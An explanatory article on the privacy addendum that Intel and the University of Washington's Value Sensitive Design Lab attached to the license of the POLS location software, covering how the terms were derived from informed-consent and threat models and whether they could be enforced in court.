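# The privacy addendum for open-source licenses by Intel and the Value Sensitive Design Lab

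## What was POLS, and why did Intel want privacy terms in its license?

In January 2006 Intel released POLS, the Privacy Observant Location System, an openly available program that let a mobile phone work out its own position. Its license included an unusual set of extra terms, the privacy addendum. The addendum required application developers (anyone building a product on POLS) to tell end users, the people carrying the phones, what would happen to their location data, and to let them refuse where practicable. Intel's researchers developed it with the Value Sensitive Design Lab at the University of Washington and a group of outside lawyers and legal scholars. *Development of a Privacy Addendum for Open Source Licenses* (Friedman, Smith and colleagues, 2006) describes the work. Springer published the paper in the proceedings of UbiComp 2006, a conference on computing built into everyday devices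 and surroundings.

Open-source licenses normally govern who may copy, change and distribute a program. Friedman and her co-authors wrote that nobody had yet extended these licenses to a social value such as privacy. They wanted to know whether a workable license could protect such a value, and whether lawyers could turn the protections into enforceable terms.

### Value Sensitive Design

Value Sensitive Design (VSD) is a method of accounting for human values, such as privacy, throughout the design of a technology. It has its roots in a 1992 paper by Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn on human agency and responsible computer system design, and Friedman named it in the mid-1990s. In 1999 Friedman and Kahn joined Alan Borning at the University of Washington, where the three set up the VSD Lab (Friedman and Hendry, *Value Sensitive Design*, 2019). The lab drew on the Information School and the psychology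 and computer science departments.

The method has three parts. In conceptual investigations, researchers work out whom a technology affects and which values are at stake. In empirical investigations, they study how people understand and use the technology. In technical investigations, they examine which of its features support or hinder a value and what the designers could build differently. The two analyses behind the addendum, of informed consent and of threats, were conceptual investigations.

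VSD also rests on the view that a technology and its social setting shape each other, and Friedman and colleagues expected this to happen with POLS. Because the program produced a person's location in real time, the legal terms would have to address the dangers of that information. The terms would in turn shape the software. For example, if end users can withdraw their consent, a developer has to build a control for doing so.

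### How Place Lab and POLS found a position

POLS was a sister system to Place Lab, open-source software from Intel Research Seattle that located laptops, handheld computers and phones from the radio signals around them. Intel's *About POLS* lists problems with the two main alternatives developers had at the time. Few phones had a GPS receiver, and GPS worked badly indoors and between tall buildings. Mobile operators could locate a phone through their own networks, but they charged for each query and held the user's location.

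Place Lab and POLS relied instead on radio beacons, fixed transmitters that broadcast an identifying code, such as Wi-Fi access points and the towers of GSM, then the most widespread mobile-phone standard. The beacons had to be mapped first, and much of the mapping came from hobbyists called war-drivers, who drove around with a GPS receiver and a radio and logged which beacons they picked up at each point. Averaging the points where a beacon was logged gives its estimated position. *Place Lab* (LaMarca, Chawathe and colleagues, 2005) put the number of beacons with known positions at about 2.2 million, most of them Wi-Fi access points.

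The device carries a copy of this list, or the part that covers one city or country. Its radio picks up the codes of the beacons in range, and the software looks up each code in the stored list. A component called a tracker then combines the positions into a single estimate of latitude and longitude. The simplest tracker averages them, so for *n* beacons at positions *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the estimate is (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ)/*n*. More elaborate trackers also use signal strength. Place Lab included a particle filter, which keeps many candidate positions and gives more weight to those that fit the latest readings. It improved accuracy by about 25% but needed more computation.

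Every step takes place on the device. Friedman and colleagues call this an "in-bound information only" architecture, in which the device receives signals and can calculate its location without sending anything out. An operator's network, by contrast, has to locate the phone before it can send the location to the user.

The Place Lab team tested coverage and accuracy separately. They defined coverage as the share of a person's time during which the system could produce a fresh estimate, not the share of the earth's surface. Three people from the researchers' social circle (an immunologist, a home maker and a retail clerk) carried receivers through parts of their ordinary days, which gave about ten hours of logs for each technology. GPS worked 4.5% of the time on average, Wi-Fi beacons 94.5% and GSM towers 99.6%. Three people are a very small sample, but the ranking is hard to doubt because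 the gap is so wide and is easily explained by how much of the day people spend indoors.

To measure accuracy, the researchers drove around three areas in and near Seattle for an hour each. They used half of the log from each drive to map the beacons and the other half to test the location estimates against GPS.

| Area | Wi-Fi alone: median error (coverage) | GSM alone: median error (coverage) | Both: median error (coverage) |
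|---|---|---|---|
| Downtown Seattle | 20.5 m (100%) | 107.2 m (100%) | 21.8 m (100%) |
| Ravenna, residential | 13.5 m (90.6%) | 161.4 m (100%) | 13.4 m (100%) |
| Kirkland, a sparse suburb | 22.6 m (42%) | 216.2 m (99.7%) | 31.3 m (100%) |

Wi-Fi provided the precision, and GSM provided coverage where Wi-Fi was missing, most visibly in Kirkland. Because the test compared its results with GPS, which was accurate to 8 to 10 metres, the drivers had to stay where GPS worked, so the table does not directly measure accuracy indoors. The figures also do not apply to POLS, whose first version ran only on one series of HTC phones and had no Wi-Fi support, according to Intel's *Software*, the project's download page.

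### Where the protection stopped

A device that located itself could still reveal its presence or location in other ways. LaMarca and colleagues knew of no GSM phone that avoided reporting itself to its network, and some Wi-Fi devices regularly announced their presence. Downloading the beacon list for a single neighbourhood also gave the database operator a fair idea of where the user was, though downloading a whole country's list revealed much less. But the device worked out its position without an outside party, so the calculation itself gave nobody a new record of it.

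This left users in control of their location until an application obtained the coordinates. After that, the application's developer decided how to use them, and the purpose of many applications was to send the location somewhere else. Place Lab itself came with a web proxy that could add the user's position to browser requests so that websites could return local results. Another demonstration program passed the position to Google's local search. A user might want both, but a developer could also keep a history of the user's movements or give the coordinates to a third party, and nothing in the positioning method would prevent it.

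In *Experiences with Place Lab*, Sohn, Griswold and colleagues (2006), members of the Place Lab team, named spyware among the dangers and concluded that the software license had to protect users' privacy. In the company's announcement of the license, Intel and its advisers explained that they had also become worried about misuse of location technology against vulnerable people such as battered spouses. Maher (2006) forwarded the announcement in *Intel privacy initiative*, a November 2006 message to a task force of ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names.

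Intel also had a business reason to prevent abuses that would frighten people away from location services. It had made Place Lab freely available partly to create interest in location-based computing, and its announcement described privacy-sensitive norms as critical both for privacy and for public adoption of the technology.

Intel could not inspect every product that others might build, but every developer needed its permission to use the code.

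### The obstacle in Place Lab's license

Copyright gives the owner of a program control over copying, changing and distributing it. Through a license, the owner permits others to do these things on stated conditions. An open-source license lets people read the source code (the program as its programmers wrote it), alter it and pass it on. In *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)*, the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which certifies such licenses, forbids terms that discriminate against persons or groups or that bar use in a specific field.

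Friedman and colleagues adopted a simpler distinction. They called software "free" if people could use it without restriction, and "open source" if its license might contain restrictions. They said they chose this wording because it made the novelty of the addendum clear, and they knew that others drew the line elsewhere. The wording also reflected their basic commitment that a developer's right to study a program need not include a right to use it however they like.

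License conditions matter most when someone creates a derivative work, which is a new work that adapts or incorporates an existing one, such as a modified version of a program. Intel had released Place Lab under the GNU General Public License (GPL). Anyone who distributes a derivative of GPL code must put the whole of it under the GPL and may not impose "any further restrictions" on the people who receive it. These rules guarantee later users the same freedoms as the first ones.

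The Free Software Foundation, the organisation behind the GPL, explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions about version 2 of the GNU GPL* that a program linked to a GPL library (a package of ready-made code) forms a combined work with it, and that the GPL covers the whole combination. Even a small extra condition can make another license incompatible with the GPL. The Foundation considers the original BSD license, another well-known license of the period, incompatible solely because of a requirement about advertisements for the software. A duty to inform end users and let them refuse the collection of their data is a much heavier condition.

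The Place Lab team chose the GPL because many researchers knew it and because it let them use helpful code, including a faster version of Java's standard routines for handling collections of data. Using that code obliged them to license Place Lab in the same way. Intel could still have offered the parts it owned under other terms, since a copyright holder may release the same code under several licenses at once, but it could not change the terms of other people's libraries. As long as Place Lab contained those libraries, Intel could not distribute it with privacy restrictions.

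Partway through the project, therefore, the designers decided they needed new code. Friedman and colleagues write that Intel built POLS from scratch so that it could carry the addendum. Sohn and colleagues give a more practical account, in which they moved Place Lab from Java to C#, a Microsoft programming language, because Java kept their applications from using parts of a phone such as the address book and calendar. They do not use the name POLS, but their description fits it, since SourceForge, which hosted the project, lists POLS as a C# program for Windows.

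They also call the rewriting "essentially a straightforward translation". Both accounts can be right if "from scratch" refers to the code and not the ideas behind it. The team had to remove the outside GPL code, but nothing in the GPL prevented Intel from reusing its own design. The team also began keeping out any external code whose license would conflict with its plans, so programmers could no longer save time by taking whatever they found on the internet.

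The fresh start removed a barrier to commercial use as well as the barrier to privacy terms. Many large companies avoided GPL code because they feared its terms would spread to their own products, and the Place Lab team had not known how strong this concern was when they chose the GPL. Intel attached the addendum to POLS, not to Place Lab, whose license had no privacy terms. For the rest of the POLS license, Intel used the substantive terms of the Eclipse Public License, an existing open-source license.

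### The people and the path to release

Five people from the two institutions wrote the UbiComp paper. Batya Friedman belonged to the University of Washington's Information School and Peter Kahn to its psychology department. Ian Smith and Sunny Consolvo worked at Intel Research in Seattle, and Jaina Selawski at Intel Corporation in Santa Clara, California. Smith and Consolvo had also co-written the 2005 Place Lab paper, so the group had first-hand knowledge of the positioning software. A grant from the US National Science Foundation paid for part of the work, according to Intel's *Privacy License*.

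The legal drafting fell to a separate team, whose process Friedman and her co-authors do not describe. Intel's announcement credits five outside experts with helping to devise the approach:

- Deirdre Mulligan, a clinical professor of law at the University of California, Berkeley, and director of its law and technology clinic
- Pamela Samuelson, a professor at the same law school and a director of the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology
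- Paul Schwartz, also a professor of law at Berkeley
- Elliot Maxwell, a fellow of the communications program at Johns Hopkins University, who also held a research fellowship at Pennsylvania State University
- Becky Burr, a partner at the law firm Wilmer Cutler Pickering Hale and Dorr

Place Lab first appeared in April 2004, and people downloaded it more than 8,000 times over the next 18 months. As it spread among researchers and companies, its makers began to take the license seriously. The announcement of November 2006 refers to discussions over the previous year and a half, so they began around spring 2005. The earliest idea was to put privacy commitments into Place Lab's own license, but the GPL was an obstacle. POLS appeared as a project on SourceForge on 6 December 2005, and Intel released it to the public in January 2006 with the addendum in its license.

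## How did the researchers decide what the license should demand?

Friedman and colleagues began with a stakeholder analysis, grouping by role the people POLS could affect. They concentrated on application developers, end users, and outsiders who might exploit the system, maliciously or not. The researchers wanted to protect end users without making unrealistic demands of developers, given that outsiders might attack the system.

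They then used a model of informed consent to decide what to require of developers, or at least recommend to them, and a threat model to identify the harms they wanted to prevent, whether caused by a developer or a third party. They had learned from earlier VSD projects that strict protection can make a product tiresome to use, and that some protections need techniques nobody has invented yet. They planned to relax protections that made a product tiresome, and to set aside those that weren't yet possible until the techniques existed, much as standards of medical practice change with medical knowledge.

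The researchers based these conceptual investigations on published literature and their own experience with location systems. They report no interviews or user tests of their own, and they do not report asking developers how much extra work they would accept. Their introduction cites earlier studies of users, including two from Intel that Ian Smith and Sunny Consolvo co-wrote, but they do not connect any term of the addendum to a finding from those studies.

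### What Intel's earlier studies had found

Consolvo led one of these studies, which appeared at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction in 2005. It used experience sampling, in which researchers interrupt people during their day and ask about that moment. According to Endert's university course slides, *Location Disclosure* (2009), 16 adults took part for two weeks and answered hypothetical requests for their location.

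The participants' answers depended on who was asking and why. They would usually give either the detail most useful to the person asking or nothing. Iachello, Smith and colleagues (2005) report in *Control, Deception, and Communication* that participants would share their location with 11 people on average, and none would share it with more than 23. The participants had also taken a standard survey of attitudes to privacy in dealings with companies. Iachello and Hong (2007) point out in *End-User Privacy in Human–Computer Interaction* that the survey results did not correlate strongly with participants' willingness to tell other people where they were.

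In the other study, Iachello and colleagues gave 11 people in the Seattle area phones with Reno, a messaging program for asking where someone was and replying with a place or an activity. The participants were members of two families with teenage children, and friends of those children. They used Reno for 14 to 18 days and made 212 disclosures, of which 34 were automatic. They reported only three cases of deception, such as replying "Driving" while still in the office. Seven of the 11 said they would deliberately ignore a message to show that they were unavailable.

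After a week the researchers switched on two automatic features. One answered requests from chosen people, and the other sent a message whenever the user reached a chosen place. Only three participants set up either feature. Just one of the others gave privacy as a reason, while the rest were unsure how the features would behave and felt no need for them. But *Social Disclosure of Place* (Smith, Consolvo and colleagues, 2005) describes an earlier trial in which eight members of the research team and their families used Reno for five days, and the automatic messages proved useful. Iachello and colleagues attribute the difference to the people in the earlier trial having designed the program around their own needs. The work on the addendum ran a similar risk, because the researchers again had to judge largely from their own experience what other people would want.

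The researchers could have learned from the two studies that people care who receives a disclosure and for what purpose, and that they want to decide case by case. Both points support a detailed notice and an easy way to refuse. But the participants were thinking about family, friends and colleagues, and Reno sent its messages directly from one phone to another, so no company built up a history of anyone's movements. The studies therefore offered little guidance on how long a developer should keep data, whether a buyer of the data could pass it on, or whether people would understand a notice about either. People's attitudes to companies were also only weakly linked to what they disclosed to acquaintances, which is another reason not to apply the findings to developers. Finally, Reno users could refuse a request by ignoring it, but people whose phones report to a developer in the background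 never see a request.

### The informed consent model

Friedman and colleagues went through the six parts of the informed consent model, which researchers had already applied to network security, web browser cookies and web-based email. For each part, they required what seemed reasonable with current techniques. Where a protection was desirable but too difficult, they recommended it or left it out.

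| Part | Meaning | Outcome for the addendum |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | People receive accurate information about what will happen and why | Required: what the developer collects, how the developer uses it, who receives it and how long it is kept |
| Comprehension | People understand what they are told | Required: a reasonable effort to make the notice understandable |
| Voluntariness | Nobody coerces or unduly manipulates them | Set aside |
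| Competence | They have the mental, emotional and physical capacity to consent | Set aside |
| Agreement | They have a clear and continuing opportunity to accept or decline | Required: a visible choice before collection. Recommended where practicable: a continuing choice and a way to withdraw |
| Minimal distraction | The other five parts do not overwhelm them | Required: reasonably simple ways to inform people and obtain agreement |

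The addendum's disclosure requirements closely follow the general model, but the researchers' list does not include the model's requirement to explain how the person's identity will be protected. They added a requirement to disclose whether a recipient may transfer the information and whether the same principles still apply afterwards. This addition suits location data, which can pass through several firms after it leaves the phone.

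No developer can guarantee that every user understands a notice, so the researchers asked for one reasonably designed to be understood. Their example is a friend-finding program that a woman uses to locate her sister. She should learn from the notice that the program will also reveal her own location to her spouse and to her friends Alice, Bob and Chris. A general statement that the program "shares location data" would be accurate but would not identify who receives her location.

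The requirement for agreement was harder to settle, and the researchers and their reviewers disagreed about how active a user's agreement had to be. In its full form, the model would let people withdraw their consent at any time and perhaps take back data they had already given. The researchers did not require either. A developer who has merged someone's data into a total and kept no link to that person may be unable to identify and remove it. Some useful applications might also run on devices that users cannot regularly reach to change a setting.

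The researchers dropped voluntariness and competence from the license's requirements because the developer and the end user never meet. A doctor talking to a patient can notice confusion or a domineering relative, but Friedman and colleagues wrote that nobody knew how to make such assessments at a distance. They left open whether to restore both requirements if that changed.

This is a good reason not to make developers certify each user's state of mind, but a weaker reason to have no rule on voluntariness at all. Developers cannot verify comprehension at a distance either, yet the researchers still required a reasonable effort towards it. They could have treated voluntariness the same way, for example by forbidding developers to withhold unrelated features from people who refuse tracking. Participants in the Reno study had already described where pressure might come from. One teenager thought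 his parents might use automatic replies as a punishment and check his phone to make sure they were still on the list. Two adults suggested that employers could make such a system compulsory through employment contracts.

### The threat model

Consent gives people some control over the uses a developer tells them about, but an attacker does not ask for permission. The researchers therefore borrowed threat modelling from computer security, where analysts use it to find weaknesses before choosing defences. They followed five steps:

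1. Identify the system's assets, meaning the things that someone could harm.
2. Identify its vulnerabilities.
3. Classify the types of attacker.
4. Identify the points where an attacker could get in.
5. Construct threat scenarios and plans to reduce the harm.

They also counted harms that a design causes without anyone intending them. Friedman and colleagues published the four resulting classes of threat, with examples, but not the lists of assets, attackers and entry points behind them. They did not estimate how likely or serious each threat was, so the classes show the range of possible harms but are not in order of priority.

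**Disclosure to unauthorised parties** covers cases where someone's knowing a fact is harmful in itself. In the paper's example, a system reveals to a friend of Alice's that she spends almost every Tuesday evening near a building labelled Alcoholics Anonymous. This can embarrass her even if the friend does nothing with the information. Disclosure can also disturb a person's solitude, as when an employer sees that an employee on holiday has returned to the hotel and telephones. A travelling salesperson might accept the same monitoring during working hours, so permission depends on the time as well as the recipient. The researchers responded with a general warning about malicious use and a specific one for vulnerable people.

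**Unauthorised use of individual information** occurs when someone uses data for a purpose other than the one for which the person gave it. The researchers distinguished harms to attention, physical welfare, data privacy and property. If Chris usually walks home through a certain alley at 7 PM, a mugger can use his location history to learn where to wait. Location data can also reveal a home address, because people spend most of their time at home and at work, and a burglar can use it to learn when the owner is out. Some people, such as past victims of domestic violence, face greater physical danger. To protect against unauthorised use, the researchers added a further requirement that identifiable information be deleted at reasonable intervals once nobody needs it.

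**Unauthorised use of aggregated information** involves the same four harms, but the attacker starts with a group rather than a chosen victim. The mugger may know only that somebody walks alone down the alley at 7 PM on most evenings. In another example, 102 people appear to be at addresses listed as businesses in the yellow pages, so a burglar could assume that many of their homes are empty. The researchers proposed deleting the links between totals and individuals when they were no longer needed. This would make it harder for the burglar to find out where those 102 people live, but it wouldn't hinder the mugger, who needs only a place and a time.

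**Unauthorised inference with unexpected external information** arises when someone combines properly disclosed data with facts from elsewhere. For example, Alice agrees to let Bob see her location at certain times of day. Bob uses his knowledge of the city's demographics to conclude that she spends much of her free time in an area with a particular political affiliation. The researchers judged this beyond the developer's control, because a developer cannot know what else Bob knows or will find out, and they wrote no protection against it.

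This last class is not clearly separate from the others. The burglar in the earlier example also needs outside information, the yellow pages, and an attacker who works out a home address relies on general knowledge about how people spend their days. Developers cannot prevent such inferences, but they can make them harder by collecting less precise locations, recording them less often and deleting them sooner. The deletion rule the researchers adopted for other threats would therefore also reduce this one, at least when the inference depends on a long history.

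The researchers also identified threats that had little to do with privacy, such as inaccurate locations, outages and deliberately falsified output. They recorded these but left them out of the addendum.

### Putting the two together

The researchers started with the consent analysis because its results were more specific than the threats. Notice before collection and a continuing opportunity to agree became most of the Location Aware Privacy Principles, the four rules in Addendum 2. The researchers then went through the threats to look for requirements that the consent analysis had not already produced.

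A general warning about risk overlapped with the duty to inform, so the researchers merged the two into a notice on the program's first screen. The special warning for vulnerable people was new. The idea of shortening the time a threat is active was also new, and it led to the rules on deletion and security. The consent model had required developers to say how long they would keep data, but a developer could have met that requirement by announcing a period of ten years. A duty to delete unneeded data limits how long developers can keep it.

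The threat analysis also changed the researchers' view of good consent. Because the danger of a disclosure depends on when and where it happens, they concluded that people might need to agree to sharing in particular circumstances as well as with particular recipients, and to turn sharing on and off easily. But they allowed for developers' legitimate need to use personal information to provide a service, fix faults and maintain the system.

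The threat model depended on the consent model in another way. All four classes concern *unauthorised* disclosure, use or inference, and whether something is authorised depends mainly on what the end user agreed to. If an employer or a controlling partner pressures someone into sharing their location, the sharing is formally authorised and so falls outside the threat classes. The consent analysis does not cover it either, because the researchers had set voluntariness aside. The closest protection is the warning to vulnerable people, which helps only those who are free to act on it.

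### The family carpool

Friedman and colleagues illustrate disclosure with a parent who uses a location program to coordinate family activities such as driving children to soccer. The program collects the parent's current location, including a place name such as Seward Park. It shows the location to the spouse and children, keeps it for a matter of hours, and does nothing to hide the parent's identity. They take the example no further, but it also shows how the rest of the two analyses would work.

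Under the consent model, the developer would have to explain these facts in words a busy parent could follow, and give the parent a visible way to decline, before collecting any location. Where feasible, the parent could stop sharing after the match. An alert on every drive would soon be a nuisance, so the controls would have to be simple. The omissions would matter if the family also put the program on a ten-year-old's phone, because the child might not understand the notice or feel able to refuse, and the developer would have no duty to consider either possibility.

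The threat model also covers people outside the family. A stranger who gained access could learn where the parent was that afternoon (unauthorised disclosure) or use that information to burgle the house during the match (unauthorised use). Records from many families could show which neighbourhoods empty out on match days (a threat from aggregated data). The spouse might also notice that the parent had stopped near a clinic and draw a conclusion, and the addendum would offer no specific protection against that.

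The storage period shows most clearly what combining the consent and threat models adds. Under the consent model, the developer tells the parent that the data is kept for "a matter of hours." The threat model adds a reason to enforce that limit, because a thief who obtains one afternoon's data learns much less than one who obtains a season of regular journeys. Deletion would not protect the family from someone watching in real time, so the developer would still need to secure the system.

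### Was the combination better than either model alone?

Friedman and colleagues say one contribution of their work is to show that "more comprehensive privacy solutions may be possible" when designers combine the two approaches. Their account supports a modest version of this claim. They trace the detailed notice and the opportunity to refuse to the consent analysis, and the special warning and the deletion rule to the threat analysis, so the combined list of requirements is longer than either analysis would have produced alone.

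The improvement may not have come from the method. The same people carried out both analyses, and they might have found some of the missing protections by spending more time on just one. A longer list of protections may also not protect people better, particularly if developers ignore it or users do not read the notices. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to give comparable teams the consent model, the threat model or both, allow them equal time, and have outsiders judge the results.

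A small study from the same period shows how such a test might begin. In *An Evaluation Of The Comprehensibility and Usability Of a Design Method*, Iachello and Abowd (2005) asked three pairs of master's students to design privacy-sensitive systems on paper. They offered the students a different method, based on weighing an application's usefulness against its risks to privacy. Two pairs designed a program for finding people by mobile phone. The pair that used the method listed 11 design choices and three threats, while the pair that declined it listed eight choices and no threats. The first pair's choices overlapped slightly more with an expert's design (27% against 21%).

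Even this comparison proves little, because the students chose whether to use the method and nobody controlled how long they worked. Iachello and Abowd warned against comparing the counts and drew no quantitative conclusions. The evidence for the addendum's combined method is even weaker, since it comes from one team's work on one system with no comparison group. The carpool example and the gap over coerced consent suggest that the two models complement each other in some places and miss the same problems in others.

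## What does the addendum require, and who could enforce it?

The addendum has two parts. Addendum 1 is the legal framework, and Addendum 2 contains the four Location Aware Privacy Principles. Both apply to any "Work", meaning a product that contains or derives from POLS code.

### Addendum 1: the legal framework

A developer who uses POLS accepts six terms:

1. Compliance with the addendum is a material condition of the license.
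2. The developer will put the same terms into any license it gives other developers, and will bind any company that acquires it.
3. Developing, using or distributing a product is an enforceable public commitment to comply.
4. The developer will follow the privacy principles whenever it collects, uses, discloses or stores personally identifiable location information.
5. End users may enforce the terms as third-party beneficiaries, people outside a contract who may enforce it because the parties made it for their benefit.
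6. A violation may be an unfair or deceptive trade practice under state and federal consumer protection law.

Friedman and colleagues call the fifth and sixth terms critical because they are meant to make the rest enforceable. The license is a contract between Intel and the application developer, and normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it. The end user, whom a breach is most likely to harm, is not a party. The sixth term was meant to help the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, and the Department of Justice. The researchers hoped that a developer's acknowledgement would make an unfair practice easier to prove in court.

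The developer must also display a warning when someone first installs the product, and again at reasonable intervals. In it, the developer tells users that the application, or malicious software exploiting it, may send their location to application providers or others online, and asks them to consider their circumstances and safety. The developer then declares that it follows the privacy principles, which "require us to get your prior informed consent", and links to its privacy policy.

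Finally, the developer agrees to follow, where practicable, a set of best practices that Intel Research and the University of Washington would publish online. The license that Intel posted with POLS still has the placeholder "URL TBD" instead of the website's address.

### Addendum 2: the privacy principles

**Notice.** Before collecting any personally identifiable location information, the developer must tell end users what it will collect, how it will use the information, who will receive it, and how long or how often the developer will disclose it. The developer must also tell users what a recipient may do with the information, whether the recipient may pass it on, and whether the recipient must follow the same principles.

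**Refusal.** "To the extent reasonably practicable under the circumstances", the developer must give users conspicuous notice that they can prohibit all or part of this and provide a reasonably simple way to do so. Where practicable, users should be able to refuse case by case.

**Deletion.** The developer must regularly delete identifiable location information that neither the user nor the product still needs.

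**Security.** The developer must adopt safeguards suited to the sensitivity of the data.

The legal team separated these principles from the framework so that someone releasing a different technology, such as open-source biology software that handles genetic data, could keep Addendum 1 and write a new Addendum 2. The team also thought the split might help the addendum win acceptance, since people who disagreed about location privacy could still support the general scheme. The best practices website was similarly meant to keep technical detail out of the legal text.

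The separation is incomplete, however, because Addendum 1 refers to location information in its fourth term, and its required warning is entirely about location. Anyone adapting it for genetic data would have to rewrite those parts too.

### Differences between the analysis and the text

The researchers' analysis concluded that a developer must obtain users' consent before collecting any data. The most important difference is that the principle on refusal requires the developer only to tell users they can refuse, and only where that is reasonably practicable. If a user does nothing, the developer may therefore collect the data. Intel's announcement, which Maher forwarded, described the requirement as "opt-out capability".

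Yet the compulsory warning tells users that the principles require their prior informed consent. A developer who copies the warning word for word and follows the refusal principle exactly may be promising to get users' consent without doing so.

Friedman and colleagues say they disagreed about active consent partly out of concern that passive consent might suit certain applications, such as those that run in the background and should not have to "ask for user permission at every turn". This is a good argument against constant requests, but an application could still ask once, at installation, and collect nothing until the user agrees. The researchers did not think the addendum was too strict on developers, but they suspected it was too lenient in places, and gave active consent as their example.

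The published text also lacks the special warning for vulnerable people that the researchers say they added, although they list a first-screen notice about these groups among the addendum's technical consequences. The nearest wording is the general advice to "be aware of your circumstances and your safety", which every user sees. Someone hiding from a former partner might realize that this applies to them, but it doesn't mention being found by a particular person.

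The rules on keeping data also changed. According to the consent analysis, developers should tell users how long they will retain information, but the notice principle instead covers how long or how often they will disclose it. A developer could truthfully answer "once an hour" without mentioning that it stores every reading for years. According to the threat analysis, developers should also delete the links between aggregated data and individuals, but the deletion principle covers only personally identifiable information. The license does not define that phrase, so a developer could argue that it excludes a history labelled with a device number instead of a name. That argument is weak, because a home address inferred from the history could still identify the person.

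### An example: a friend-finder that sells location histories

Suppose a company builds a friend-finding app on POLS. The app displays the required warning, and its privacy policy explains that chosen friends will see the user's location. The company also keeps a year of each user's location history and sells it to a data broker, a firm that trades in personal information, without telling anyone.

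The sale breaches the notice principle, because users did not know about the broker or what it could do with the data. It also breaches the refusal principle, because users could not prohibit a sale they did not know about. The company should also have deleted the records of last year's journeys, because the program does not need them to show where friends are now.

The addendum does not prohibit selling location data outright. If the company had disclosed the sale, named the buyer and offered an easy way to refuse, it could have satisfied the principles on notice and refusal. The deletion principle would then be the main obstacle, but the company could still sell recent data before deleting it.

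The broker has not accepted the POLS license and owes the users nothing under it. The second term of Addendum 1 binds later developers and any firm that acquires the company, but not a firm that buys only its data. Any enforcement under the license therefore has to start with the friend-finder's developer. None of the later cases relevant to the developer's position concerned POLS.

### Loss of the license and a copyright claim

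The first term of Addendum 1 makes the privacy rules material terms. Under the base license, a developer loses its rights if it breaks a material term and does not correct the failure within a reasonable time of learning of it. It must then stop using and distributing POLS as soon as reasonably practicable, though its obligations continue.

The developer might keep its license by ending the sales promptly. But that might not correct the failure, because the broker would still have the histories.

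If the developer lost its license and kept distributing the application, Intel could sue for copyright infringement. The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit's decision in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) supports this kind of claim. Robert Jacobsen managed an open-source project for controlling model trains. A competitor copied some of its files but left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and the description of changes that the license required. The lower court had treated these requirements as contractual promises, which would have left Jacobsen with a contract claim. The appeals court held that they were conditions limiting the permission to copy, so someone who ignored them could be liable for infringement. It relied partly on the license's wording, including the phrase "provided that".

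The POLS addendum is at least as explicit, since it calls compliance a "material condition". But the requirements in *Jacobsen* concerned how people copied and distributed the code, whereas selling a location history involves no copying of POLS. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit relied on this distinction in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010). Blizzard, which makes the online game World of Warcraft, had forbidden players to use programs that played for them. The court held that a player who did so broke the contract but did not infringe copyright, because the conduct did not involve any of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. The court reasoned that otherwise software owners could turn any conduct they disliked into infringement by making it a condition of the license.

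On that reasoning, Intel would have a weak copyright claim over the sale and a much stronger one over any copies the developer distributed after losing its license. The developer could respond by replacing POLS with other positioning software, and copyright law would not require it to recover the histories or compensate the people in them.

A developer might also try to avoid the addendum through a provision that Intel kept from the Eclipse Public License. It lets distributors switch to any new version of the agreement, which only the Eclipse Foundation may publish. The Foundation released version 2.0 of its license in 2017, without privacy terms. Intel could reply that this was a new version of the Eclipse license, not of the POLS agreement. That seems the better reading, but Intel could have prevented the argument by rewriting the provision.

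Only a copyright owner can bring an infringement claim, so the friend-finder's users would depend on Intel, or on another contributor whose code the developer had used, to bring one.

### A suit by an end user

The fifth term of Addendum 1 is meant to free users from this dependence. The closest test of the idea is a dispute over the GPL. Software Freedom Conservancy, a US nonprofit, bought a Vizio television that ran on Linux, the open-source operating system, and asked for the source code that the GPL requires distributors to provide. It considered Vizio's response inadequate and sued in a California court in October 2021. Copyright holders had brought all earlier US cases on these versions of the GPL, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The Conservancy sued as a customer, claiming to be a third-party beneficiary.

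Vizio argued that federal copyright law displaced such a contract claim. The judge rejected this argument in December 2023 and declined to end the case without a trial (DLA Piper, *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue*, 2024). But the judge did not decide that customers were beneficiaries. The Orange County Superior Court's *SFC vs Vizio order partially granting SFC first MSA* (2024) repeats the earlier finding that the GPL's language was "not so certain so as to preclude other interpretations".

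The Conservancy also argued that Vizio had made a contract directly with it by offering the source code in a menu on the television. In a tentative ruling in December 2025, the judge was inclined to agree and to reject the third-party argument, mainly on procedural grounds, according to Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC*. In February 2026 the judge sent both arguments to trial because the two sides disputed what the license was intended to do, who had asked for the code, and when. Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* (2026), a law firm's account, reports no verdict and gives August 2026 as the trial date. The Conservancy's case page, last updated on 27 February 2026, lists the case as ongoing, with a trial in late 2026.

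A friend-finder user would start from a stronger position than the Conservancy because the POLS developer has expressly agreed that end users may enforce the terms. The GPL has no clause naming customers as beneficiaries, so the Conservancy has to establish that intention from the rest of the license and from disputed evidence. The user's complaint also concerns personal data, which is further from the subject of copyright than a demand for source code. The user could also borrow the Conservancy's other argument and treat the on-screen declaration about consent as a direct promise. But the Vizio rulings come from a California trial court and do not bind other courts, and New York law governs the POLS license.

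The rest of that license is a bigger problem for the user. Intel attached the addendum to terms written to protect software makers from lawsuits, and three of those terms could weaken the user's claim.

**The liability disclaimer.** Neither a recipient of POLS nor a contributor is liable for any damages arising from the program's use or distribution, "except as expressly set forth" in the agreement. The friend-finder's developer is a recipient, so it could rely on this protection. The user could reply that the right to enforce the addendum is an express exception. But the addendum contains no mention of damages, and a court could give effect to both provisions by ordering the developer to stop the sales and delete the data while refusing compensation. However, New York courts generally refuse to let such disclaimers excuse gross negligence or intentional wrongdoing, which might help the user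 if the sale was secret.

Intel's base license adds a further obstacle. A developer who distributes a compiled program under their own terms must exclude liability for damages on behalf of all contributors, and anyone who distributes POLS counts as a contributor. Read literally, this requires the friend-finder's developer to disclaim liability for damages to the people the addendum protects. Friedman and colleagues gave users the right to sue because users were most likely to suffer damages, but they do not discuss how that right fits with the disclaimer.

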